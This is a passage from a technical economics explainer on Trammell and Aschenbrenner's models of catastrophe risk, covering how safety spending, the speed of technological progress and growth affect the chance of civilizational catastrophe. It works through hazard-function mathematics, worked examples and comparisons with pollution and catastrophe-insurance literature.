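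Now the planner always gives up some consumption for safety, as long as the future has positive value. In the paper's second simulation, which changes little else, x is slightly below 1 from the start, and the hazard rate rises smoothly, levels off and falls. By my calculation, the planner would give up a little over 1 percent of potential consumption today, which seems much more sensible than giving up nothing.

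The long-run growth rates don't change, because they depend on how the hazard rate behaves when x is close to zero, and this function has the same shape there as the original, scaled down by the factor ε. But evidence on present-day safety spending comes from a world where x is close to 1, so it can help locate t* but is almost no use for estimating the part of the curve that determines long-run survival.

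### Redundant safeguards

The power function x^β is convenient but isn't derived from any particular mechanism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also derive a hazard function from how safeguards might work. In this version, each unit of consumption has some chance of triggering a catastrophe, and society can add safeguards to each unit. Every additional safeguard multiplies that chance by the same fraction, as it would if safeguards failed independently and a catastrophe required all of them to fail.

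If society consumes a share x, it has (1 − x)/x units of safeguards for each unit of consumption. That is one at x = 1/2, three at x = 1/4 and nine at x = 1/10. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, the danger from a unit of consumption falls to a tenth, a thousandth and a billionth of its original level. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A · x · e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where b measures how reliable each safeguard is. A failure rate of one in ten means b = 2.3.

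As before, safety effort starts only after a period in which x = 1. In the long run the hazard rate falls at g(γ − 1), which is 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent with the simulation's values. The sacrifice also grows much more slowly, because x falls in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. With b = 2.3, people would still consume about 8 percent of their potential in year 1,000, compared with about 0.002 percent under the original function.

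This is a more attractive future, but it depends on safeguards failing independently. Real safeguards often share a weakness, such as a power supply or badly trained staff. Nine safeguards with a common flaw might be little better than one, and the hazard rate would then fall more slowly than the formula implies.

### When consumption stops growing

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove that, across a wide class of hazard functions, the hazard rate falls to zero whenever the function lets consumption grow without limit. They keep γ above 1 and assume that safety effort has constant or diminishing returns, that full effort would remove the hazard, and that the hazard rate responds at least as strongly to x as to A.

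Some functions in the class don't let consumption grow without limit. To find out which, imagine that consumption stays at some level C while technology advances for ever. The planner compares the value of a little more safety with the value of a little more consumption:

R(C) = (∂δ/∂x) · v̄ · C^γ / A, as A becomes very large,

where v̄ is the ceiling on v, and ∂δ/∂x is the increase in the hazard rate per unit of x. If R(C) stays above 1 at high levels of consumption, a rich enough planner prefers safety to any further increase, and consumption can't grow for ever.

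The simplest example is α = β = 1, which makes the hazard rate δ̄C. With the simulation's other values, consumption stops at about 24 and the hazard rate stays at 0.29 percent, the same as for the planner who could only freeze technology. When β equals α, choosing a lower x has the same effect as halting progress, so the option to mitigate adds nothing.

A hazard function that rises much more slowly, such as the logarithmic one in *The Economics of p(doom)*, can have the same effect. With that function in this model and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent today, the planner would stop increasing consumption at around 700, nearly 80 times the present level, and the hazard rate would stay near 0.3 percent.

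A lower discount rate raises v̄, so it can turn endless consumption growth into stagnation but never the reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the future could therefore justify controls strict enough to end consumption growth, even while technology continues to advance.

Growth without limit isn't always enough for survival, because the hazard rate must fall fast enough. Roughly, consumption has to grow faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), or faster than the square of time when γ = 1.5. Exponential growth at any positive rate eventually meets this condition, but growth that slows over time may not.

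### The same curve in pollution models

The hazard function closely resembles an older one for environmental damage. Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) models an economy that can choose cleaner production but produces less output as a result. As in the basic model above, a poor society makes no effort to reduce the damage, so pollution rises with income until cleaning up becomes worthwhile, and then abruptly begins to fall.

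Stokey's pollution model differs from the catastrophe model in two important ways. People eventually have clean air even if pollution falls slowly after its peak, but if the hazard rate falls too slowly, nobody survives to benefit. Stokey's economy also has to accumulate capital, so sustained growth depends on whether ever stricter regulation reduces the return on capital. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that technology grows at rate g even when society gives up 97 percent of its potential consumption, so safety effort never slows progress in their model. This assumption is optimistic, because a society under such strict controls might well invent less.

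Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, point out that in Stokey's pollution model the share of potential output spent on reducing pollution approaches 100 percent. By most estimates, pollution control in the United States has actually cost no more than 1 or 2 percent of GDP, while emissions of regulated pollutants have fallen. Brock and Taylor conclude that progress in clean technology must have caused much of this decline.

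In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, x also falls toward zero. Their general results show that this still happens when new technology lowers the hazard rate at a given x, unless the effect is strong enough. At γ = 1.5, each 1 percent advance in technology would have to lower the hazard rate by at least about 0.5 percent to keep x from approaching zero. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list both technological solutions and rising willingness to pay as ways that progress can reduce risk. If the history of pollution is any guide, technological solutions may be the more important of the two, in which case the sacrifices in the simulation would be far too large.

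The timing also looks wrong. *The Green Solow Model* points out that in models like Stokey's, emissions per dollar of output begin to fall only when total emissions do, and that US data on five pollutants from 1950 to 2001 strongly contradict this. In the simulation, the hazard rate per unit of consumption likewise stays constant at 0.012 percent until t*, then starts to fall at the same moment as the total hazard rate. Making the first safety measures very effective weakens this pattern, which is another reason to prefer that version for the near term.

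### When a catastrophe destroys a share of consumption

Everything so far depends on richer societies being willing to give up a larger share of what they have, which isn't true in every model of catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies which threats a society should avert when it faces several, including bioterrorism, pandemics and climate change. It finds that society shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit by what society would pay and the cost by a permanent tax on consumption, as they explain in a later set of slides, *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (2017).

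A catastrophe in the 2015 model lowers consumption, and society continues afterward. Pindyck (2013), in *Projects to Avoid Catastrophes*, gives a simple version in which the catastrophe has a probability p and destroys a fraction φ of future consumption, and society can pay a share of its consumption for a guarantee against the loss. To see how wealth enters, consider a single date and let w be the largest share that society would pay. For γ other than 1, w satisfies

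((1 − w)C)^(1−γ) = (1 − p) · C^(1−γ) + p · ((1 − φ)C)^(1−γ).

C^(1−γ) appears in every term and cancels, so w is the same at every level of consumption. With γ = 2, rich and poor people would both give up about 1 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing half of it.

If the catastrophe is extinction, utility afterward is zero however rich people were before it, so C no longer cancels. The table compares the two cases at γ = 2.

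| Consumption | Share paid to avoid a 1% chance of losing half of consumption | Share paid to avoid a 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the main difference between their work and Martin and Pindyck's. If catastrophes destroyed a fixed share of consumption, growth alone would give people no reason to spend a larger share on safety. They might still spend more as technology became more dangerous, but wealth would no longer help lower the hazard rate.

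*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) extends the earlier model to catastrophes that cause deaths. Including deaths doesn't necessarily bring back the wealth effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put Pindyck and Martin's later paper on lost consumption and lost lives in the same class as the first, because its catastrophes are still equivalent to proportional cuts in consumption.

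A proportional cut in consumption is a natural way to describe a severe recession or lasting damage to farmland, but it can't easily represent extinction. When γ is 1 or more, utility falls to negative infinity as φ approaches 100 percent, so society would give up almost all its consumption to avoid even a tiny chance of such a loss. A modeler can use a smaller φ to represent extinction, but then rich and poor societies would give up the same share of consumption to prevent it.

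## Mitigation and the optimal speed of progress when development itself is dangerous

A planner who can pay to make existing technology safer always wants faster progress. Jones's planner stops for a different reason, which is that developing the next technology is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two problems in an appendix to the December 2024 version of their paper. Their planner chooses both the speed of development, Ȧ, and the consumption share, x, and the hazard rate is

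δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

With ζ = 0, this is the state-risk model again. With x fixed at 1, it is the model in which Jones's planner stops.

If society had to grow at a constant rate g, the planner would choose only x, and the earlier results would carry over with α + ζ in place of α. In Jones's case (α = −1 and ζ = 1) with γ = β = 2 and 2 percent growth, the hazard rate would eventually fall by about 1.3 percent a year, fast enough for civilization to have a chance of surviving forever. But a planner who could stop growth might still prefer to do so.

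### Choosing speed and safety together

Suppose society has stopped at technology level Â, and the planner considers a brief burst of development at speed Ȧ, after which society would stop for good. Compared with stopping now, each year of the burst changes expected utility by

a · Ȧ − δ · v − (u(Â) − u(Âx)).

The first term is the benefit of new technology, each unit of which is worth a = u′(Â)/ρ = Â^(−γ)/ρ because it raises consumption in every later year. The second term is the expected loss from a catastrophe, where v = u(Â)/ρ because a society that has stopped developing technology is perfectly safe. The last term is the utility people lose by consuming less during the burst.

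The planner sets x as before, by comparing the utility of a little more consumption with the extra danger. This gives

x = the smaller of 1 and (δ̄ · β · Â^(α+γ−1) · Ȧ^ζ · v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)).

Faster development raises the hazard rate and so makes safety effort more valuable. At low speeds, the no-effort limit binds. Setting the second expression equal to 1 gives the speed at which effort begins:

Ȧ₀ = (δ̄ · β · Â^(α+γ−1) · v)^(−1/ζ).

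The planner then asks whether going slightly faster is worthwhile. Since x is already at its best value, small adjustments to it have almost no effect on the total, so it can be held fixed in this calculation (economists call this the envelope theorem). For speeds below Ȧ₀, the marginal gain from speed is

Â^(−γ)/ρ − ζ · δ̄ · Â^α · v · Ȧ^(ζ−1).

For speeds above Ȧ₀, it is

Â^(−γ)/ρ − ζ · K · Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1),

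where K = δ̄ · Â^α · v · (δ̄ · β · Â^(α+γ−1) · v)^(−β/(β+γ−1)), which doesn't depend on speed.

The benefit is the same in both expressions, but the exponent on Ȧ in the cost differs. Without effort, it is ζ − 1, so going faster makes each step cheaper only if ζ is below 1. With effort, the exponent is negative whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Below this threshold, the marginal cost of speed shrinks toward zero as development accelerates, while the marginal benefit stays at Â^(−γ)/ρ. A fast enough burst of development therefore gives the planner a net gain, however large the net loss at moderate speeds.

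### A worked example

The following invented example is not from the paper. It uses γ = β = 2, ρ = 2 percent and Jones's hazard rate with δ̄ = 0.1, so each 1 percent gain in technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe without safety effort. Without mitigation, the planner stops at a technology level of 11. Suppose society has nevertheless reached Â = 20.

Utility is then 0.95 and v is 47.5. A 1 percent gain in technology is worth 0.025, which is less than the expected loss of 0.0475 from a 0.1 percent risk, so the planner refuses it. The table shows the same 1 percent gain when the planner chooses x optimally at each speed.

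| Growth rate per year | Consumption share x | Time for a 1% gain | Expected loss from catastrophe | Utility lost by consuming less | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 2 years | 0.0475 | 0 | −0.0225 |
| 1% | 81% | 1 year | 0.0310 | 0.0119 | −0.0179 |
| 2% | 64% | 6 months | 0.0195 | 0.0140 | −0.0085 |
| 3.8% | 52% | 3 months | 0.0127 | 0.0123 | 0 |
| 10% | 37% | 5 weeks | 0.0067 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |
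| 20% | 30% | 18 days | 0.0042 | 0.0059 | 0.0149 |

Safety effort begins when growth reaches about 0.53 percent a year. A burst of growth is better than stopping only if growth exceeds about 3.8 percent a year, the rate at which society consumes about 52 percent of its potential. Above that rate, the net gain keeps rising as growth gets faster, so there is no optimal speed.

The sacrifice also grows with speed. At a speed that would double technology every six days, consumption would fall to the level at which life is worth no more than death. The planner would accept this because it would last only a moment. The full-effort limit never binds, but the optimal plan gets as close to it as the speed of research allows.

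### Why slow progress is worse than fast progress

Each technological advance carries a risk, but the cost of safety depends on how long the advance takes. If a 1 percent gain takes two years, society has to hold down its consumption for two years to protect itself. If the same gain takes five weeks, society can accept a much deeper cut in consumption because the cut ends sooner.

At growth of 0.2 percent a year in the example, the unmitigated hazard rate is only 0.02 percent. A 1 percent cut in consumption would lower utility by 0.0005 units a year, and the reduction in danger would be worth less than 0.0002. The planner therefore leaves x at 1 and doesn't mitigate, so the planner faces the same choice as in Jones's model and reaches the same answer.

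Effort begins at 0.53 percent growth, but it doesn't make progress worthwhile immediately. A planner at Â = 20 will accept a risk of at most 0.053 percent for a 1 percent gain, even if safety is free. Risk falls to that level when x reaches 73 percent, at growth of about 1.4 percent a year. Until growth reaches that rate, speeding it up increases the yearly loss. Beyond that rate, faster growth helps, but it doesn't make up for the lower consumption until growth reaches 3.8 percent.

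The difference between slow and fast progress doesn't depend on the first safety measures being weak. If the hazard function makes the first measures extremely effective (and ε = 0.6), the planner always makes some safety effort, but at very low speeds that effort is tiny and slow progress is still worse than stopping. A burst becomes worthwhile at about 2.5 percent growth instead of 3.8 percent, with x at about 64 percent.

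Speed here means the pace during a burst of growth, not the long-run average. A society could average 2 percent growth by growing at 20 percent for a tenth of the time and pausing for the rest. In the example, each 1 percent gain would then bring a net benefit of 0.0149, whereas under steady 2 percent growth it would bring a net loss of 0.0085. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this kind of alternation, known as chattering, in their model without mitigation when ζ is below 1. With mitigation, it can be worthwhile at higher values of ζ as well.

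The discount rate also matters here, although it cancels out of Jones's stopping rule. People give up consumption during the burst and benefit later, so a patient planner finds the trade more attractive. In the example, halving ρ to 1 percent halves the necessary growth rate to 1.9 percent.

### What the threshold means

With β = 2, the threshold 1 + β/(γ − 1) is 5 when γ = 1.5, 3 when γ = 2 and 2 when γ = 3. It rises without limit as γ approaches 1.

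These are high values of ζ. At ζ = 3, doubling the speed of development makes the hazard rate eight times as high at a given x, and each step four times as dangerous. Going faster can still be worthwhile because the planner responds to the higher danger with more safety effort, and most of the cost of going fast comes from that effort.

At high speeds, the utility lost by consuming less is about β/(γ − 1) times the expected loss from catastrophe, so the total loss is about 1 + β/(γ − 1) times that expected loss. At a given x, going 1 percent faster adds ζ percent to the expected loss from catastrophe, which is a smaller percentage of the total loss. If ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), the total loss rises by less than 1 percent while the benefit rises by the full 1 percent, so the loss per step falls.

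A higher γ lowers the threshold, even though it usually makes people more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that when γ is high, the marginal utility of consumption rises quickly as x falls. After an acceleration, a small cut in x is therefore enough to balance the cost and benefit of safety again. With β = 2 and ζ = 1, doubling the speed leads the planner to cut consumption by 24 percent when γ = 1.5 but by only 16 percent when γ = 3, so the risk of each step falls less when γ is higher.

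The table shows the results for a planner with γ above 1 who has already passed the stopping level that would apply at ζ = 1.

| Value of ζ | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fast enough progress beats stopping | Fast enough progress beats stopping |
| 1 | Stopping is best | Fast enough progress beats stopping |
| Between 1 and 1 + β/(γ − 1) | Slow enough progress beats stopping, and there is a best speed | Both slow enough and fast enough progress beat stopping, and there is no best speed |
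| Above 1 + β/(γ − 1) | Slow enough progress beats stopping, and there is a best speed | Slow enough progress beats stopping, and there is a best speed |

So when γ is above 1, stopping is never optimal if the planner can mitigate. When ζ is above 1, this follows from the case without mitigation, because a planner who can pay for safety can also choose not to. When ζ is 1 or below, it follows from fast bursts.

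The result rules out stopping but doesn't identify the best path, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a burst of development only with permanent stagnation. A planner who expected to develop more technology later would value the future differently and might choose another speed.

### When both slow and fast progress beat stopping

For values of ζ between 1 and the threshold, the planner can have two good growth rates, one slow and one fast, with worse ones between them. In the earlier example with ζ = 2, the unmitigated hazard rate is 5 times the square of the growth rate. Let γ = β = 2 and ρ = 2 percent. At Â = 11, the slow option is still growth of 1 percent a year with no safety effort. Growth between 1 and about 8 percent is worse than this, but growth above about 8 percent, with consumption cut to 31 percent of its potential or less, is better.

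At Â = 101, a burst would need growth of about 130 percent a year to beat the slow option of 0.1 percent, and people would have to live on about 2 percent of potential consumption. The fast option is still mathematically possible, but no society is likely to carry it out. For a rich society with ζ = 2, the practical advice is therefore to go slowly, as it is without mitigation.

When ζ exactly equals the threshold, the marginal cost of speed stops changing once safety effort begins. The best speed then depends on the technology level, Â. Faster is always better when Â is low, but a slow, finite speed is best when Â is high. The December 2024 text likens the high-Â case to values of ζ below the threshold, but the inequality appears to be reversed, because a finite speed is best for values above it.

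A numerical check confirms this. Let γ = β = 2 and ρ = 2 percent, which puts the threshold at 3. Let the unmitigated hazard rate be 37 times the cube of the growth rate, or about 0.03 percent a year at 2 percent growth. At Â = 5, every increase in speed is worthwhile. At Â = 20, the best speed is about 2.2 percent a year with no safety effort, and going faster only reduces the planner's gain. The switch occurs at a technology level of about 11.

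### If speed has a ceiling

The proof that stopping is never optimal at ζ = 1 requires that bursts can be arbitrarily fast. In the worked example, the necessary speed rises as society gets richer.

| Technology level Â | Growth needed for a burst to beat stopping | Consumption share at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 15 | 2.6% | 65% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 52% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 29% |
| 101 | 13.3% | 20% |
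| 1,001 | 49% | 6% |

If growth can't exceed 2 percent a year, about the historical American average, the planner stops when technology reaches a level of about 13, because every feasible speed beyond that point is worse than stopping. This is only slightly above the level of 11 at which Jones's planner stops. With a ceiling of 10 percent, Jones's figure for growth driven by AI, the planner stops at 65. Mitigation delays the end of progress in both cases but doesn't prevent it.

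The planner also gains little from continuing. With a 10 percent ceiling, moving from a technology level of 20 to 65 takes about 12 years, during which people consume between about a quarter and two-fifths of their potential and face about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. After subtracting these losses, continuing raises the value of the future by about 0.4, or less than 1 percent of v. The gain is small because utility at Â = 20 has already reached 95 percent of its upper bound. A planner with slightly different preferences, or one who disliked a 1 percent chance of extinction more than expected utility implies, could easily decide to stop.

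Research costs would have a similar effect. The model assumes that, apart from the added danger, 20 percent growth is no more expensive than 2 percent. In practice, faster growth needs more scientists and equipment, and additional researchers are likely to contribute less than the first ones. Steep enough costs would give the planner a finite best speed, as in the model without mitigation. With mitigation, they could also make stopping best again in a rich society.

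More effective safety effort has the opposite effect. If β is 5 instead of 2, a burst at Â = 20 requires growth of only about 1.2 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate that β is above 80 for well-targeted spending today. At β = 80, growth of less than 0.1 percent a year would be enough, with people consuming about 98 percent of their potential consumption. The difference between slow and fast progress would then hardly matter. But their estimate is based on spending of less than 0.1 percent of consumption, and the next 2 percent seems unlikely to be nearly as effective.

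### One safety measure for every experiment

The advantage of a burst depends on the x^β term in the hazard rate. When society gives up a share of its consumption, the danger from every experiment falls by the same percentage, however many experiments are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this nonrivalry.

One example has two experiments, with ζ = 1 and β close to 1. If society runs them one after the other, it must halve consumption for two periods to halve the risk of each. If it runs them at the same time, halving consumption for one period gives the same protection.

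Some measures do work this way. A city that monitors its wastewater for new viruses can detect an outbreak early whichever laboratory it came from, so it doesn't need a new system each time another laboratory opens. Other measures have to be bought again for each experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the safety equipment that every laboratory needs, and acknowledge that the hazard function overstates the savings from doing everything at once.

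The conclusion can reverse when equipment must be bought for each laboratory. In the worked example at Â = 20, if equipping the laboratories needed for a 1 percent gain in technology costs 2 percent of one year's potential consumption and halves the risk, the gain is worth 0.025 and the remaining expected loss is 0.02375. That leaves 0.00125 to cover the cost of the equipment.

At 1 percent growth, society gives up 2 percent of its consumption each year. This lowers utility by about 0.0010, so progress is worthwhile. At 10 percent growth, society has to equip ten times as many laboratories in a year and gives up 20 percent of its consumption. The utility loss per 1 percent gain rises to 0.00125, and the planner only breaks even. At 20 percent growth, the loss is about 0.0017 and the planner would rather stop. Faster growth no longer reduces total safety spending, and it concentrates that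 spending in a short period when people have less left to consume.

Whether this planner eventually stops depends on how well the equipment works. A richer society can afford more equipment, but will continue only at a lower risk. When γ = 2, the acceptable risk per step falls roughly in proportion to 1/A. If the risk of an experiment falls faster than 1/A as spending on its equipment rises in proportion to A, the planner can continue at a slow enough speed. If it falls more slowly, progress stops at some level, as in Jones's model.

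Real safety measures mix the two kinds, and even a shared measure can become overloaded. A wastewater monitoring program that handles one alarm a month may cope badly with one a day. The case for bursts is therefore strongest when society can catch most of the danger at a single point, and weakest when each experiment can go wrong in a different way.

### Safety that takes time to build

In the model, safety effort works as soon as people pay for it. At 10 percent growth, society cuts consumption to 37 percent of its normal level for five weeks while technology advances 1 percent, then returns to normal. Most real protections can't be turned on and off like this. Inspectors need training, and a monitoring system has to run for some time before anyone can tell an unusual reading from a normal one.

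If the measures in the worked example had to be in place for a year before the burst began, that year of preparation would reduce utility by about 0.083, more than three times the value of a 1 percent gain in technology. A burst at 10 percent growth would have to last nearly a year to make up for the loss, so only long programs could justify this kind of preparation. Rapid alternation between bursts and pauses would also lose its appeal, because society would have to keep paying for safety during the pauses.

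A delay in learning whether an experiment has gone wrong would cause a similar problem. A pathogen might spread for months before anyone noticed it, so the planner would have to keep paying for protections after the burst ended, which would reduce the savings from developing quickly.

### Speed without safety effort

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives on the December 2025 version of the paper, draws the lesson that risk "is outrun" rather than removed by waiting. This argument has some merit for state risk, but in the worked example the danger comes from development, and speed alone doesn't help. At 10 percent growth with no safety effort, the harm from a 1 percent gain still exceeds its benefit by 0.0225, the same as at 0.5 percent growth. Faster growth benefits the planner only if the planner also gives up more than 60 percent of potential consumption.

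*Strategy* also advises executives to express caution through "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". The model supports heavy spending on safety, but braking is still better whenever that spending is unavailable or the necessary speed cannot be reached.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also suggests that speed achieves little without mitigation. In its model, a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk from AI, however much AI accelerates growth.

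The appendix to the December 2024 paper may make stopping look better than it is, because it assumes that a society that stops is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress in the abstract of their December 2025 version that this assumption fails if any risky technology already exists. But state risk strengthens the case for a burst only if new technology, or the wealth it brings, helps to reduce that risk. A background hazard that development can't change lowers the value of the future and the value of new technology by the same percentage, just as a higher discount rate would. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year raises the growth needed at Â = 20 from 3.8 to about 4.0 percent.

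## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total chance of catastrophe

A planner may want fast progress only because it brings consumption sooner, so the planner's preference doesn't show whether fast progress is safe. Someone who cared only about survival would ask how the pace of technology changes cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that question by adding up the hazard in a different order.

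### Adding up risk by technology level

Cumulative risk is normally a sum over dates. But if technology keeps advancing, society passes through every technology level exactly once, and the sum can run over levels instead:

X = ∫ δ dt = ∫ δ · (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here X is cumulative risk, and 1/Ȧ is the number of years it takes to gain one unit of technology. Each level of technology adds to X its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends at that level. In the simulation with state risk, going from A = 9 to A = 10 takes 5.3 years at 2 percent growth and adds 0.006 to cumulative risk. At 4 percent growth it takes half as long and adds 0.003.

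An acceleration in this sense moves society along the same path faster, whereas a temporary boost raises A and then disappears. If A were 50 percent higher for one year today, the hazard rate would also be 50 percent higher that year, and society would then return to its old path with no lasting gain from the added risk. After mitigation begins, the same boost would lower the hazard rate by about 8 percent while it lasted, because a richer planner spends more on safety.

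### When the danger comes from existing technology

With state risk and no change in safety effort, the hazard rate at each technology level doesn't depend on how fast society reaches it. Acceleration only shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers cumulative risk even while it raises the hazard rate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a sudden ten-year leap from the present day of their simulation, which multiplies A by 1.22. The hazard rate jumps at once from about 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year. But society skips the ten years it would have spent getting there, which removes

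0.001 · ∫ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 · (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

from cumulative risk, with t running from 0 to 10. The probability of surviving forever rises by a factor of 1.011, from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent.

In the simulation, the leap raises the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years from about 2.6 to 3.1 percent, because the hazard rate peaks sooner. The leap lowers the chance only over periods longer than about a century, so people alive when it happens would face only the added danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

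The leap helps only if cumulative risk is already finite. If it is infinite, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite, and the catastrophe eventually happens either way. A permanent acceleration can make infinite cumulative risk finite. Suppose the hazard rate halves whenever technology doubles. If technology gains the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t and cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grows by the same percentage every year, the hazard rate falls exponentially, cumulative risk stays finite, and survival becomes possible.

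Optimal safety effort strengthens the case for faster growth in two ways. First, it can make cumulative risk finite, as it does in the simulation. Second, expecting faster growth makes the future more valuable, so once mitigation is under way, the planner gives up more consumption for safety at each technology level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, for γ above 1, an acceleration lowers cumulative risk by at least as much as the time saved at each level would on its own.

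In the simulation, extra caution accounts for only a small part of the benefit of faster growth. If growth doubled to 4 percent from today onward, society would spend half as long at each level of A. With safety effort at each level unchanged, cumulative risk would fall from 0.43 to about 0.215, and the probability of survival would rise from 65 to 81 percent. The value of the future at A = 15 would also be about 5 percent higher, but the extra caution this prompted would lower the hazard rate at that level by only about 4 percent.

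*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier form of this argument, from Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, in which faster growth means more danger each year but fewer dangerous years. The 2023 paper adds that this depends on a sufficiently rich society actually spending a lot more on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also compare growth with patience, since people who worry about the long-term future often argue for a lower discount rate, ρ. They point out that a permanent proportional rise in A affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in ρ does. In the long run of the simulation, the sacrifices people make are roughly similar, since doubling A lowers the consumption share at a given date by 34 percent and halving ρ lowers it by 24 percent. But greater patience reduces the risk much more. Halving ρ lowers the hazard rate by 43 percent, while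 doubling A lowers it by only 13 percent because it also gives people more dangerous technology.

### Permanent stagnation

If technology stops at a level with any state risk, the hazard rate stays constant, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, civilization has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000.

Returning to an earlier, safer time wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that puts the world back in its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might fall a great deal, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If the century were repeated enough times, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

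Growth can also be too slow. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, its growth rate in year t is k/t, which fades over time. Survival is then possible only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)).

With the simulation's parameters, the threshold is 5, so by year 500 technology would still have to grow by more than 1 percent a year.

When γ is below 1, a catastrophe is certain eventually whether or not technology grows, but growth can make it happen sooner. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other parameters, civilization would last another 930 years on average if technology were frozen today. If growth continues, the average remaining time is 200 years once the hazard rate reaches its long-run level.

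### When the danger comes from development

With transition risk, going faster shortens the time spent on each step but also raises the hazard rate during it. Cumulative risk becomes

X = ∫ δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) · x^β dA.

Before mitigation begins, x = 1, and a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if ζ is below 1.

After mitigation begins, the planner responds to the higher hazard rate. Going 1 percent faster lowers x by ζ/(β + γ − 1) percent, so the risk of a step changes by

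ζ(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) − 1 percent.

This is negative when ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), the same threshold that determines whether very fast bursts of development can appeal to the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state both results in their Proposition 3. The table shows how doubling the speed of development changes the risk of a step when β = 2.

| ζ | Before mitigation | Mitigation, γ = 1.5 | Mitigation, γ = 2 | Mitigation, γ = 3 |
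|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% | −44% | −41% |
| 1 | 0 | −43% | −37% | −29% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% | −21% | 0 |
| 3 | +300% | −24% | 0 | +41% |
| 5 | +1,500% | 0 | +59% | +183% |

At ζ = 2, the same acceleration doubles the risk of a step if society makes no safety effort, but reduces that risk by a third if society does make an effort and γ = 1.5. Acceleration is less safe when γ is higher because the planner then cuts consumption less in response to extra danger, as with bursts of development.

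Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that ζ is probably below the threshold. They assume β > α + ζ; otherwise, survival would require consumption to fall toward zero. Under this assumption, ζ is below the threshold if either ζ ≤ 1 or both γ ≤ 2 and α ≥ −1. The condition on α means that a 1 percent gain in technology, made at the same speed Ȧ and with the same x, is no safer at a higher technology level. They regard values of γ up to 2 as standard in macroeconomics.

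Proposition 3 covers only brief accelerations, which barely change the value of the future. A long acceleration could raise or lower that value, because development now brings its own danger. If the acceleration lowered it, the planner would take less care, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

### Stopping and slowing down

When all the danger comes from development, stopping is the safest choice, but slowing down can be more dangerous than continuing at the same pace. This happens, for example, when there is no mitigation and ζ is below 1.

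Unless a society stops advancing, it eventually takes every remaining technological step, so its speed affects only how dangerous each step is.

This contrast depends on an unlimited future. Over 1,000 years, slower growth is much safer. With Jones's hazard rate and δ̄ = 0.1, a society that grows at 2 percent a year without mitigation has an 86 percent chance of catastrophe in that period. At 0.1 percent growth, the chance is about 10 percent, because the society takes a twentieth as many steps.

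### The growth rate that minimizes risk

The 2024 paper analyzes state risk and transition risk in separate models. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner weigh the two against each other and look for the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development brings more consumption and less risk.

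In a passage that 2PM quotes, they argue that faster growth raises transition risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence (ζ above 1), which can make the safest growth rate finite. They also argue that the safest rate is above zero if there is any state risk. The newer version counts technological solutions as a source of safety, alongside rising willingness to pay.

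The growth rate at which each 1 percent gain in technology carries the least total risk depends on how the two kinds of risk compare. The table gives this rate for an invented example without mitigation, in which development carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year at 2 percent growth and this hazard scales with the growth rate to the power ζ.

| ζ | State risk 0.01% a year | State risk 0.1% a year | State risk 1% a year |
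|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 8.6% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

With ζ = 2 and a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, a 1 percent gain carries a 0.14 percent risk of catastrophe at the safest growth rate. The risk is 0.23 percent if growth slows to 0.5 percent a year, because society is exposed to existing dangers for longer, and 0.27 percent if growth rises to 5 percent a year.

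Every entry is positive, but in half of the twelve cases a society growing at 2 percent a year would reduce its risk by slowing down. 2PM goes too far in claiming that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". Zero growth can be unsafe without present growth being too slow. If neither new technology nor wealth ever brings state risk close to zero, cumulative risk is infinite at every growth rate, so no rate minimizes it.

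### A very high peak

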